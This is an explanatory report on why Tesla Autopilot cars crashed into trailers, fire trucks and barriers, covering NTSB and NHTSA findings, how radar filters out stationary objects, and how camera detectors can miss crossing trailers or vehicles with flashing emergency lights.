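# Driver-assistance crashes into stationary objects and the joint failure of camera and radar

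## Driver assistance, its sensors and the crashes in outline

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving while a person stays responsible for all of it. Tesla's Autopilot combined two such systems, cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and steering that holds the lane. Between 2016 and 2021, a number of Teslas running Autopilot hit trailers crossing the road, the end of a highway barrier, and parked fire trucks and police cars, all of which an attentive driver would have braked for. The cars had both a camera and a radar facing forward. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined four of the crashes closely, and much of what the public knows about them comes from its files.

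### Level 2, Autopilot and emergency braking

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Autopilot is Level 2, or partial automation, which means that the system steers and controls speed while the driver does everything else. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes of Ford cars, lists detecting hazards and noticing failures of the automation among the driver's duties. The system takes over watching the road only at Level 3 and above. A Level 2 car that heads for a truck without reacting has therefore not violated the definition of its level, which makes it harder to say that Autopilot "failed" in these crashes.

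Autopilot is a bundle of functions, described most fully in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), which covers the first of the four crashes. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets, brakes to keep a following distance when it detects a slower vehicle ahead, and accelerates back to the set speed once the lane clears. Autosteer keeps the car within its lane markings and works only while Traffic-Aware Cruise Control is on. A car is "on Autopilot" when both are running. A third function, for changing lanes, is not relevant here.

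Neither of them is meant to prevent collisions. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* quotes Tesla's warning to Model S owners that the cruise control "is not a collision warning or avoidance system". Two other functions serve that purpose, and they stay on in the background, with or without Autopilot, unless the driver switches them off. Forward collision warning alerts the driver, with a message and a sound, that a collision ahead is likely. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts an imminent collision. On the 2015 Model S, both used the camera and the radar, and Tesla designed them to prevent rear-end collisions by recognising slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane.

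A car on Autopilot therefore had two systems that could brake for an obstacle. The cruise control could treat the obstacle as a slower vehicle and brake early. If it didn't, AEB could brake at the last moment.

Tesla has since stopped using the name Autopilot on new cars in the United States. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that the name misled buyers, and Tesla has stopped using it in its marketing there, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Ro (2026) reported in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* that US buyers could now add only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control.

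### One radar, one or more cameras

Tesla added a forward radar to all its cars in October 2014 (Tesla, *Upgrading Autopilot*, 2016). These first-generation cars also had a single forward camera and ultrasonic sensors around the body. Tesla changed the hardware in October 2016. Fehrenbacher (2016) reported that new cars would have eight cameras, three facing forward. They kept one forward radar and had twelve ultrasonic sensors.

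Two of the four crashes, at Williston and Culver City, involved first-generation cars. The other two, at Mountain View and Delray Beach, involved cars that were second-generation by model year. The second generation had two extra forward cameras, but the crashes still happened, so the problem was probably not limited to one camera or one version of the software.

At highway speed, the car depended on the camera and the radar, because the ultrasonic sensors have a range of only a few metres. They send out pulses of sound and pick up the echoes, which is useful for parking and for noticing a car alongside. At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 metres every second, so it would reach a stationary object five metres ahead in about a sixth of a second.

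Cameras and radar work on different physical principles. A camera records light, and software then has to work out from the image what is in the road and how far away it is. A radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance and the speed at which it is approaching or receding, but it gets little information about what the object is. According to Fortune (2016), in an article on Tesla's plans for the radar, radar works well through smoke and rain, is worse than a camera at detecting people, and has serious trouble with wood and plastic. Metal, by contrast, reflects radio waves so strongly that the concave bottom of a soda can on the road may look like a large and dangerous object.

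Tesla presented the pairing of camera and radar as a safeguard. In its October 2016 announcement, quoted in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Production Adds Self-Driving Hardware* (2016), the company said the radar supplies data "on a redundant wavelength" that gets through heavy rain, fog and dust. The radar still works in fog that blinds the camera, and a wooden crate that barely registers on the radar may be in plain view of the camera. If the two sensors mostly fail in different conditions, they should rarely both miss the same object.

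### Four crashes

The crash at Williston, Florida, was the first fatal one in the United States with partial automation engaged, according to the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*. A truck turned left across a divided highway, and a Model S ran under the side of its semitrailer, which sheared off the car's roof. Almost three years later, a Model 3 crashed in nearly the same way at Delray Beach, also in Florida.

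The two California crashes were different. In Culver City, a fire truck responding to an earlier accident was parked diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights on. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla changed lanes to go around the truck, and the Tesla accelerated into the back of it. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes how a Model X in Mountain View moved left into the gore, the paved wedge between a highway and an exit lane. There it hit a crash attenuator, a cushion meant to crumple in front of the end of a concrete barrier. An earlier crash had already wrecked the cushion. The Tesla drivers died in the Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes, and nobody was hurt in Culver City.

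The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) reports that the car in the Mountain View crash hit the barrier with no attempt to slow and no alert to the driver. In the Delray Beach crash, investigators found that the car neither warned the driver nor started emergency braking, and they attributed this to "the system's design limitations" (*Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020, a copy of their brief in the AI Incident Database).

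| Crash | Date | Object struck | Impact speed | Collision warning | Did the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida | May 7, 2016 | Side of a semitrailer crossing the road | 74 mph (119 km/h) | None | No |
| Culver City, California | January 22, 2018 | Rear of a parked fire truck | 30.9 mph (50 km/h) | 0.49 seconds before impact | No; it was accelerating |
| Mountain View, California | March 23, 2018 | Damaged crash attenuator at the end of a concrete barrier | About 71 mph (114 km/h) | None | No |
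| Delray Beach, Florida | March 1, 2019 | Side of a semitrailer crossing the road | 69 mph (111 km/h) | None | No |

The one warning in the table came too late to be of practical use. At 31 mph, a car travels about seven metres in 0.49 seconds. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites in its 2026 report, drivers who had glanced away for barely a second needed 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard.

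"None" in the warning column means only that the car gave no alert. We can't tell from it which sensor missed the object, or whether either did. At Williston, Tesla gave investigators 53 recorded variables. The examples the NTSB lists, such as speed, steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead, are products of the system's processing. Investigators also recovered camera images from the car, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event. At Culver City they had no camera data. In both cases they depended on Tesla to retrieve the data.

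The four crashes also cannot be used to work out a failure rate. The road safety regulator had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into incidents involving Teslas and driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB investigated a handful. Its files describe individual crashes in detail, but they do not count the times a Tesla braked for a stopped truck and avoided a crash.

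### Two agencies and the meaning of "probable cause"

That regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects, and can seek recalls and issue fines, as the Associated Press (2019) explained when NHTSA and the NTSB sent teams to Delray Beach. The NTSB, an independent agency, has none of these powers over carmakers. It works out why accidents happened and recommends changes.

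NHTSA and the NTSB both investigated the fatal Williston crash, and their findings are compatible because they addressed different questions. NHTSA examined whether the car had fallen short of its design. It opened a defect investigation in June 2016 and closed it in January 2017, having identified no defect in Autopilot or AEB and no incident in which either had failed to perform as designed. None of the dozen manufacturers it asked had designed emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, to brake for vehicles crossing the car's path. The NTSB examined the design's role in the crash and concluded in September 2017 that Autopilot's design had contributed to it.

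The NTSB depends on persuading others to act. In 2017 it recommended that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA had no such method when the Delray Beach crash happened in 2019, and the NTSB named that as a contributing factor. The NTSB had also asked six carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is paying attention. By August 2019 all of them except Tesla had replied.

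The NTSB ends every investigation with a statement of probable cause, its judgement of which circumstances together produced the accident. The board makes this judgement to prevent future accidents. Under federal rules, its investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and a statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. A probable cause is not a finding that a particular component broke or performed badly. None of the four probable cause statements contains the word "camera" or "radar".

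The NTSB cited the Tesla driver in the probable cause of each crash. For Williston and Delray Beach, it listed the truck driver's failure to yield, then the inattention of a Tesla driver who relied too much on the automation, and then a design that let the driver disengage from driving. For Culver City, it cited the driver's lack of response to the fire truck, together with a design that permitted the same disengagement. The Mountain View finding comes closest to faulting the system. There the NTSB listed first that Autopilot had steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and then the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on a phone.

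The emphasis on the driver is reasonable. In a Level 2 car the driver is the safeguard against everything the system misses, and at Williston the truck could have been in the driver's view for up to 10.4 seconds. Anyone who wants fewer deaths soon will start with the driver. But this emphasis leaves mostly unexplained why a car with two forward-looking sensors did not respond to a semitrailer, which left the driver as the last safeguard. This report is about that failure.

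### Why did neither sensor save the car?

Bad weather does not explain all of these crashes. The Williston crash happened on a clear afternoon on a dry road, with the sun high and behind the car. The obstacle was not small or made of a material that radar has trouble detecting.

Both sensors may have missed the object, each for its own reason. Or one sensor may have detected it and the software discarded the detection; Tesla told the NTSB that automatic emergency braking on the Culver City car needed the radar and the camera to agree. Or both may have detected something that the software did not classify as a vehicle in the car's path. These explanations have very different implications for whether two sensors are safer than one, and the crash data seldom show which is right. Much of the explanation therefore has to come from how each sensor works.

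Two of the four objects were moving. One was the trailer at Delray Beach, which was crossing the road at about 11 mph. Radar measures how fast an object moves towards or away from it, and the trailer was hardly doing either, so it would have registered as nearly stationary.

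## How radar treats objects that are not moving

Car radar can detect stationary objects, contrary to a common belief. A stopped truck is a large metal reflector, and the radar receives its echo and measures its distance and closing speed. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reviews what limits radar in cars and places the difficulty at a later stage of processing. The software often ignores detections of stationary objects so that the car won't brake for bridges and signs.

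### From a radio sweep to a list of objects

A typical car radar transmits at around 77 GHz. It raises the frequency steadily over a very short sweep, then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a slightly higher frequency than the echo's, and the difference grows with the object's distance. For an object at distance R, the difference is 2KR/c, where K is the rate at which the frequency rises and c is the speed of light (*Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues*, 2023). A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, then separates the echoes by distance.

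A second Fourier transform, across many successive sweeps, gives speed. An approaching object raises the frequency of its echo, which is the Doppler effect, and the size of the shift is

f = 2vf₀/c

where v is the object's radial speed relative to the radar and f₀ is the transmitted frequency. The 2 appears because the motion shortens both the wave's path out and its path back. A car at 74 mph, the speed at Williston, covers 33.1 metres a second. With a 77 GHz radar, that gives 2 × 33.1 × 77 billion ÷ 300 million, or about 17 kHz. Every fixed object directly ahead produces this same shift, whatever it is.

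The radar determines an object's direction by comparing the echo across several receiving antennas. An echo from the left reaches the leftmost antenna slightly before the others. If all the antennas sit in one horizontal row, the radar can tell how far left or right an object is, but not how high.

AUMOVIO's *ARS 408-21 long range radar sensor 77 GHz* (2025) describes one production radar of this type, which has a range of up to 250 metres and takes a new measurement about every 72 milliseconds. A car at 74 mph travels 2.4 metres in that time. The radar can separate two speeds that differ by 0.1 metres a second. In its long-range scan, it can separate two objects 1.6 degrees apart horizontally, or 3.4 metres apart at a distance of 120 metres, which is close to the width of a lane. It can locate a lone object much more precisely, but that precision does not apply to a truck parked beside a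 guardrail. The data sheet gives a vertical field of view of 14 degrees but no vertical resolution. Nothing shows that any of the crashed Teslas carried this model, so it is only an example of the technology.

At this point the radar has a grid of distances and speeds with some energy in every cell, most of it noise. It picks out real echoes by comparing each cell with the average of its neighbours and keeping the cells that stand out. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) describes this method, known as CFAR, for "constant false alarm rate". The threshold rises and falls with the strength of the background. Later stages cannot recover an echo that falls below it, because they work only on the cells that were kept. This step is unlikely to discard a truck. Vehicles reflect most strongly when the radar faces them squarely from the front, back or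 side, according to Scholtes and Eckstein, so a trailer lying straight across the road should give a strong echo.

Finally, the radar groups neighbouring detections and follows them over time. Continental Engineering Services' *Standardized ARS Interface* (2018), the manual for the same ARS 408-21, distinguishes "clusters", which the radar recalculates every cycle, from "objects", which are clusters tracked from one cycle to the next. The radar can report up to 250 clusters or 100 objects at a time. The car's software must then choose which of these, if any, is a target.

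### Correcting for the car's own motion

From a moving car, everything fixed appears to be approaching. An object straight ahead closes at the car's full speed v. One that lies at an angle θ to the direction of travel closes more slowly:

closing speed = v cos θ

*RadarTrack* (2025) uses this relation to work out a car's speed from the echoes of fixed objects. Driver-assistance software can instead start with the car's speed and rate of turn, calculate the closing speed that a fixed object would have in each direction, and label whatever matches as stationary. The label's accuracy depends on those inputs. For example, if the Continental radar receives no speed message for half a second, it treats the car as standing still.

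The table gives the results for a car at 33.1 metres a second (74 mph) with a 77 GHz radar.

| Object | Closing speed | Doppler shift |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead at the same speed | 0 m/s | 0 kHz |
| Truck ahead at 25 m/s (56 mph) | 8.1 m/s | 4.2 kHz |
| Stopped truck in the lane | 33.1 m/s | 17.0 kHz |
| Sign 5 m above the sensor, 120 m ahead | 33.1 m/s | 17.0 kHz |
| Trailer crossing at right angles, directly ahead | 33.1 m/s | 17.0 kHz |
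| Guardrail post 9 degrees to the side | 32.7 m/s | 16.8 kHz |
| Oncoming car at 33.1 m/s | 66.2 m/s | 34.0 kHz |

Radar can easily find the moving vehicles that cruise control has to follow, because almost nothing else on the road has their Doppler shift. The stopped truck, however, has almost the same shift as the sign. Their closing speeds differ by 0.03 metres a second, and the ARS 408-21 radar can't resolve differences smaller than 0.1 metres a second.

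The crossing trailer has the same Doppler shift as a stationary object because all of its motion is sideways. *Dynamic Occupancy Grids for Object Detection* (2024), which builds maps of a car's surroundings from radar, encountered this problem. Its method assumed that moving objects have some speed toward or away from the radar, so it mapped those that had none as stationary.

The match is not perfect for a long trailer. The trailer at Delray Beach was moving at 11 mph, or 4.9 metres a second. At a distance of 100 metres, that motion gives a point on the trailer 2 metres to one side of the car's path a radial speed of 0.1 metres a second, right at the limit of the example radar. A point 8 metres to the side has a radial speed of 0.4 metres a second. The radar could in principle measure that, but it is only about 1 per cent of the car's own speed, so the car would have to measure its own speed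 to better than 1 per cent to establish that the trailer was moving.

The radar does not measure sideways speed directly. That value is always zero in the list of clusters, and the Continental manual's formula for moving objects also sets it to zero. Tracking could still reveal the sideways movement over time as a change of position, and the manual includes the labels "crossing moving" and "crossing stationary".

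### A truck or a bridge?

The shared Doppler shift is a problem because highways have stationary objects besides stopped trucks, including bridges, sign gantries, guardrail posts, manhole covers and cans, many of them made of metal. A car that braked hard for each of these would endanger the traffic behind it, and its driver would soon switch the system off.

A sign 5 metres above the sensor and 120 metres away is only 2.4 degrees above the horizontal. The example radar's beam reaches about 7 degrees up, so the sign is inside it. A radar with no vertical resolution registers the sign as an object straight ahead, 120 metres away and closing at the car's speed. A stopped truck at that distance gives the same direction, distance and closing speed. The strength of the echo helps little in telling them apart, because the gantries that hold such signs are also large metal structures.

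The sign and the truck become distinguishable as the car gets closer, because at about 41 metres the sign passes above the beam while the truck stays in it. But a car at 74 mph covers 41 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it needs about 68 metres to stop when braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared.

Engineers have found an earlier clue in how the echo's strength changes as the car approaches. Part of the radar wave bounces off the road, and the direct and reflected waves alternately strengthen and cancel each other as the distance shrinks. The higher the object, the faster the echo's strength rises and falls. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019) lists this among the known ways to tell an overpass from an obstacle in the road, a problem that arises at 50 to 200 metres. For a radar half a metre above a flat road, the sign's echo would rise and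 fall about twelve times between 120 and 60 metres, while the echo from a point 1 metre up on a truck would do so about twice. The difference is clear, but observing all of it takes 1.8 seconds, and by then the car is too close to stop. The pattern is also messier in practice, because real roads are not flat and real trucks have many reflecting points.

False braking does happen. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a driving study by comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance equipment, which looked for cases where emergency braking came on and the driver had not reacted. Of ten such events, two came from overhead structures and two from objects lying on the road, a plastic container and a metal plate. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that some cars on sale still braked for overhead structures despite the filtering.

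Filtering out more stationary returns reduces false braking but causes more missed detections. *SAFERad* (2025) examines the same trade-off for a filter on echo strength, and describes removing static points as another strategy in object detection. The choice also depends on speed. At 20 mph, the car can wait until it is close enough to confirm an obstacle, and a mistaken stop does less harm. At 74 mph, waiting that long uses up the distance it needs to brake.

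### Objects that moved and then stopped

Past motion is strong evidence that an object is a vehicle and not a bridge, because bridges never move. If the radar has tracked a car moving at 60 mph and the car then brakes to a halt, the software can keep treating it as a vehicle. This is how cruise control can follow traffic down to a standstill. For a truck that was already parked when the radar first detected it, the software has no record of motion. Scholtes and Eckstein note that software is especially likely to neglect stationary detections from objects that were not moving earlier.

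The interfaces of production radars reflect this. The Continental manual labels "stationary" and "stopped" objects separately, and "stopped" presumably marks objects that the radar had tracked in motion. Continental's *ARS410 Capacitor Issue* (2018), a presentation about a faulty component in a different radar, lists "priori stationary objects" separately in its overview of braking functions, apparently meaning those that are stationary from the start. It also lists elevation measurement among that radar's functions, so at least one production radar had some height information by 2018.

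The distinction matters especially for emergency vehicles. A fire truck that has been parked across a lane for twenty minutes never moves while the approaching car's radar can detect it. If another vehicle hides the truck until the last few seconds, the software also has little time to collect other evidence.

### What is documented about Tesla's radar

Tesla's filter is known only in outline. The most direct evidence is a footnote in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's investigation of the Williston crash. NHTSA wrote that the radar system was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same longitudinal direction as the Tesla, and that the trailer was not moving that way. It added that Tesla and its competitors designed their object classification to avoid false braking. The footnote establishes the radar system's purpose, but not whether the radar received an echo from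 the trailer or, if it did, at which stage the software dropped it.

The same document also contains evidence that Tesla did not discard every stationary radar return. According to another footnote, the system was designed to detect and avoid stationary objects in the car's path when Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was on. NHTSA also lists In-Path Stationary Object braking among the features that Tesla had added by software update since October 2015. When the agency drove a 2015 Model S toward vehicles that were stopped, slower or braking, the car avoided a collision in most of the scenarios.

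These results are compatible with the crashes, because a test track is much easier for the software than a public road. The European emergency-braking tests that Scholtes and Eckstein describe require a clear area of 3 metres on each side of the car and 30 metres ahead, so there is no gantry or guardrail close by that the software could confuse with the target.

The NTSB quotes a warning in Tesla's manual that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way and reveals one. At Culver City, the system did detect a stationary object in the car's path, and it gave a late warning when it did.

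It is reasonable to infer from other carmakers' systems that Tesla also gave less weight to objects that had never moved, especially at high speed. Volvo's manual said that its cruise control could not detect slow or standing vehicles, according to Scholtes and Eckstein. The industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid, a former automotive engineer, told Ars Technica that it was "pretty much universal" for cars to ignore stationary objects at higher speeds, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018). Tesla's thresholds are not public, and they probably changed over time, since Tesla reworked its use of radar in September 2016, after the Williston crash and before the other three.

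### What newer radars change

The most obvious remedy is to measure height. *RadarXFormer* (2026) explains that newer radars add vertically stacked antennas to the horizontal row, so they measure elevation as well as distance, horizontal angle and radial speed. These are called 4D radars, or imaging radars when the resolution is fine enough to outline the scene. *ARS548_ros. An ARS 548 RDI radar driver for ROS* (2024) describes the software interface of one such sensor, which gives a height and a margin of error for each object. The interface also has a field for whether a car could drive over the object, but that field is marked as unused.

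Fine angular resolution requires many antennas. *RadarOSV* (2026) compares a radar with 8 antenna elements, which resolves about 14 degrees horizontally, with one that has 86 and resolves about 1.3 degrees. If vertical resolution follows the same proportion, separating a sign from a truck 2.4 degrees below it at the same distance would require nearly 50 elements vertically. Measuring the height of an isolated object requires fewer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, list further limits on elevation accuracy, including calibration and stray sensitivity outside the main beam. They also note that returns remain sparse and uneven, and that echoes arriving by indirect paths still produce false objects.

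Machine learning offers another remedy. According to NVIDIA's *Perceiving with Confidence*, a dense, stationary cluster of radar reflections could be a railing, a broken-down car or an overpass, and classical processing often cannot tell which. The chipmaker trained a neural network to distinguish them. People can hardly recognise a car in raw radar data, so NVIDIA labelled the vehicles in data from lidar, a laser scanner, and transferred the labels to the radar data.

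Missing labels limit other radar research too. *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025) trains a network on RadarScenes, a set of radar recordings from real traffic, to separate static from moving detections. The static detections in RadarScenes have no individual labels, so a network can learn from this data that an object is stationary, but not whether it is a parked truck or a wall.

*SD4R* (2026) reports the best overall accuracy so far for radar alone on View-of-Delft, a standard test set of street scenes, and narrows the gap to systems that combine radar and camera. The gains were large for pedestrians and modest for cars. *ESAFusion* (2026) notes that radar still generally performs worse than lidar because its data are sparser and noisier.

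*A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) found that 78.3 per cent of a roadside radar's detections were real vehicles, and that it detected only 56.8 per cent of the vehicles present. It missed vehicles partly because Doppler-based processing is less sensitive to slow traffic, and partly because large vehicles hid smaller ones. These rates do not apply to radars in cars, which have a different task, but those radars have trouble with slow vehicles for the same reason.

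Some of the old confusions persist in recent systems. *RadarOSV* documents, among other failures, a fixed roadside structure that the network classified as a large vehicle, the kind of mistake that leads to false braking. *RaMOD* (2026), a method for detecting moving objects, still uses the Doppler pattern shared by parked vehicles, guardrails and buildings to suppress them all. That suits its purpose, but a car that relied on it alone would fail to detect a parked truck.

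Sideways motion is the hardest to fix, because Doppler measures only radial speed, however good the radar's resolution. *RadarOSV* looks for changes of position over 0.2 seconds instead. An object crossing at 2 metres a second moves 0.4 metres in that time, less than the 0.7 metres that even the 86-element radar can resolve at 30 metres. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) calculates an object's full motion from the slightly different radial speeds measured by a left and a right radar. It outperforms earlier 4D radar methods on its own data, but the difference between the two speeds shrinks with distance. For the Delray Beach trailer at 100 metres, two radars 1.5 metres apart would measure speeds that differ by only 0.07 metres a second, too little for the ARS 408-21 to resolve.

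## How the camera decides what is a vehicle

Radar measures the distance and closing speed of a stopped truck but often can't distinguish the truck from a bridge. A camera image may show clearly that the object is a truck, but it doesn't directly measure the truck's distance or closing speed. Software has to estimate both, and in most driver-assistance cameras of the 2010s it started by determining whether the object was a vehicle.

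### From pixels to a target

The camera's software identifies vehicles with an object detector, a program that learns from examples. People label a large number of images by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each car, truck and pedestrian. Training adjusts the detector until its boxes match theirs. For a new image, the detector outputs boxes, each with a class such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

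The car's software discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. A low threshold lets through shadows and signs that look a little like cars, while a high one discards real cars in poor light. The radar filter has the same trade-off between false braking and missed detections. The software then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, estimates each object's distance, and checks whether it lies in the car's path. An object must pass all these steps to become a target.

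### Distance and time to collision

The simplest way to estimate distance is from apparent size. An object of width W at distance Z appears w pixels wide in the image:

w = fW/Z

The software can estimate the distance to a vehicle as fW/w, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the vehicle's actual width and w is its width in the image in pixels. With an f of 1,000, the back of a truck 2.5 metres wide appears 25 pixels wide at 100 metres. The software can measure w, but it has to assume W from the object's class. If it misclassifies the truck as a car 1.8 metres wide, it calculates a distance of 72 metres instead of 100.

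Another clue to distance is where the object meets the road. On a flat road, nearer objects touch the ground lower in the image. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, an object 100 metres away touches the ground 13 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel changes the distance estimate by 7 or 8 metres. The method gives a large error if the lower edge of the object isn't on the ground. If the software mistook the underside of a trailer 100 metres away, 1.1 metres above the road, for the point of contact, it would find that edge only 2 pixels below the horizon and estimate the distance as 650 metres.

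A network can also learn to estimate distance directly. Tesmanian, a news site about Tesla, describes a Tesla patent for training a network this way. The method automatically pairs camera images with distances from radar and lidar, so people don't have to label the objects. If the radar data left out many stationary vehicles, the camera network would have fewer of them to learn from, and both sensors could then miss such vehicles. It is unknown whether this happened at Tesla.

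For braking, the time left matters more than the distance, and the software can calculate it without knowing the object's size. As the car approaches, the object's image grows. At a constant closing speed, the time to collision is the width of the image divided by the rate at which it grows:

TTC = w / (dw/dt)

For two frames taken Δt apart, with widths w₁ and w₂, the time left at the second frame is

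TTC = Δt / (w₂/w₁ − 1)

A car travelling at 33.1 metres a second (74 mph) is 100 metres from a stopped truck. In a tenth of a second, the truck's image grows from 25 to 25.86 pixels wide, a factor of 1.034. The time to collision is therefore 0.1/0.034, or about 2.9 seconds. Multiplying this by the car's speed gives the distance, about 97 metres, as long as the truck is stationary.

The estimate is sensitive to measurement error because the image grew by less than one pixel. A half-pixel error in the second width can put the estimate anywhere from 1.8 to 7 seconds. With frames half a second apart, the same error gives a range of only 2.3 to 2.8 seconds, but the car has covered another 17 metres by then.

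The time-to-collision formula doesn't require an object's width or class, but it does require identifying which pixels belong to it. In a system built around a detector, the bounding box provides that information, so the system can't compute a time to collision for an object without a box.

### A camera system trained on the backs of vehicles

The camera system in the first-generation Teslas used the EyeQ3, a chip from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. NHTSA wrote in its report on the Williston crash that the system relied on a large set of images of the rears of vehicles to decide what was a target. The agency added that complex or unusual shapes "may delay or prevent" the classification of some vehicles. In a footnote, it said that the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target in the EyeQ3 dataset.

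Rear views were a sensible choice for cruise control and AEB, which mostly deal with vehicles ahead in the same lane. But the side of a trailer looks little like the back of a car, because it is a long, nearly blank rectangle with a gap underneath. An overturned truck shows the camera its roof or underside. A fire truck parked at an angle shows part of its back and side, so a detector might recognise it, but later than usual.

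NHTSA's track tests are consistent with this explanation. The agency tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 with a realistic artificial vehicle that crossed or turned across their path, and neither car responded effectively. But radar also has trouble with crossing objects, so the tests don't show how much of the failure was due to the camera.

NHTSA's account covers cars from model years 2014 to 2016. The cars that crashed at Mountain View and Delray Beach were newer, so the account does not describe their software.

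### Three different failures

The camera software can fail in different ways that need different remedies, but these failures all look the same from outside the car because in each case the car doesn't brake.

The detector may produce no box, or only boxes with scores below the threshold, so the software treats the obstacle as background. Poor contrast can cause this. Tesla suggested, for example, that the white trailer at Williston did not stand out against a bright sky. A better camera or more training on images with glare or darkness might help.

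The software may also detect an object without labelling it as a vehicle. If the car brakes only for vehicles and pedestrians, it won't brake for that object. Adding training images of unusual vehicles would help with the types included, but braking for any solid object is a more general remedy.

The software may also label the object correctly but misjudge where it is. If it places a truck 150 metres away when the truck is 80 metres away, the car will brake too late. More training on what trucks look like does little to fix this error, so the car needs better calibration or a sensor that measures distance.

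### Flashing lights at night

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested how emergency lights affect object detectors. The team, from Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu, began the work because of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles.

Researchers put red and blue lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran four common detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Civic was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it swung up and down, and for three of the detectors it dipped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

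Flashing lights make the detectors' confidence fluctuate because they cause flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the colours of the car in the image. In a test with a dashboard camera, confidence varied about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency as the flashing light. The researchers found the effect with all seven driver-assistance cameras they tried and with a smartphone. The size of the effect depended on the lamp. Blue lights made little difference to Faster R-CNN, but with red and blue lights a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

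Three trackers, programs that follow objects from frame to frame, failed to bridge these dips even though the car is plainly visible between flashes. Darkness made the effect worse. In a test from five metres away, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Flare is therefore a weak explanation for any daytime crash.

The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, uses one network to remove the flare from each frame and a retrained copy of the detector to examine the cleaned image. The researchers retrained this copy on night scenes with artificial emergency lights added. The original detector still runs on the unprocessed frame, and the system combines the results, so it keeps all the original detections. The table shows the average confidence on real footage of emergency vehicles from YouTube.

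| Detector | Original | Retrained only | Retrained, with flare removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

For Faster R-CNN, almost all of the gain came from retraining, which suggests that its main problem was a lack of training examples. YOLOv3 needed both retraining and flare removal, and retraining alone made SSD worse. Removing the flare takes only about 5 milliseconds per frame. But these scores cover only vehicles that were present, so they don't show how often the retrained detectors would detect vehicles that aren't there. A carmaker would need to know that before letting the detectors control the brakes.

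The larger uncertainty is whether these findings apply to Tesla's software, because Feldman and colleagues had footage from a Tesla camera but no access to Tesla's detector. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System* says that the researchers do not know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested, and that most systems may already be protected. NHTSA told the team that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing. This supports the general finding, but the agency did not name the systems or the cause.

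Data from one crash are consistent with this. In February 2021, a 2019 Model X on Autopilot hit police vehicles that were blocking a highway lane at night in Montgomery County, Texas. The Wall Street Journal obtained dashcam footage and partial logs for a 2023 video report, and a transcript is on VoiceTube, a language-learning site. Earlier in the drive, the car had recognised a vehicle about 120 yards (110 metres) ahead. Before the crash, it recognised something in its path only 37 yards (34 metres) before impact. Hard braking from 54 mph takes about 36 metres, which left no margin. The report also gives the time of recognition as 2.5 seconds before impact, which conflicts with the distance, since a car at 54 mph covers 37 yards in 1.4 seconds.

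Experts who reviewed the footage thought that the flashing lights had produced a hazy image, which the software probably did not recognise as a stopped vehicle. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the video. The logs record when the car recognised something, but not why it took so long.

### The overturned truck at Fontana

On May 5, 2021, at about 2:30 a.m., a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit an overturned semi-truck in Fontana, California. The Tesla's driver, Steven Hendrickson, died. The Wall Street Journal obtained footage and partial data from the car for a 2024 video that covers the crash and is transcribed on VoiceTube.

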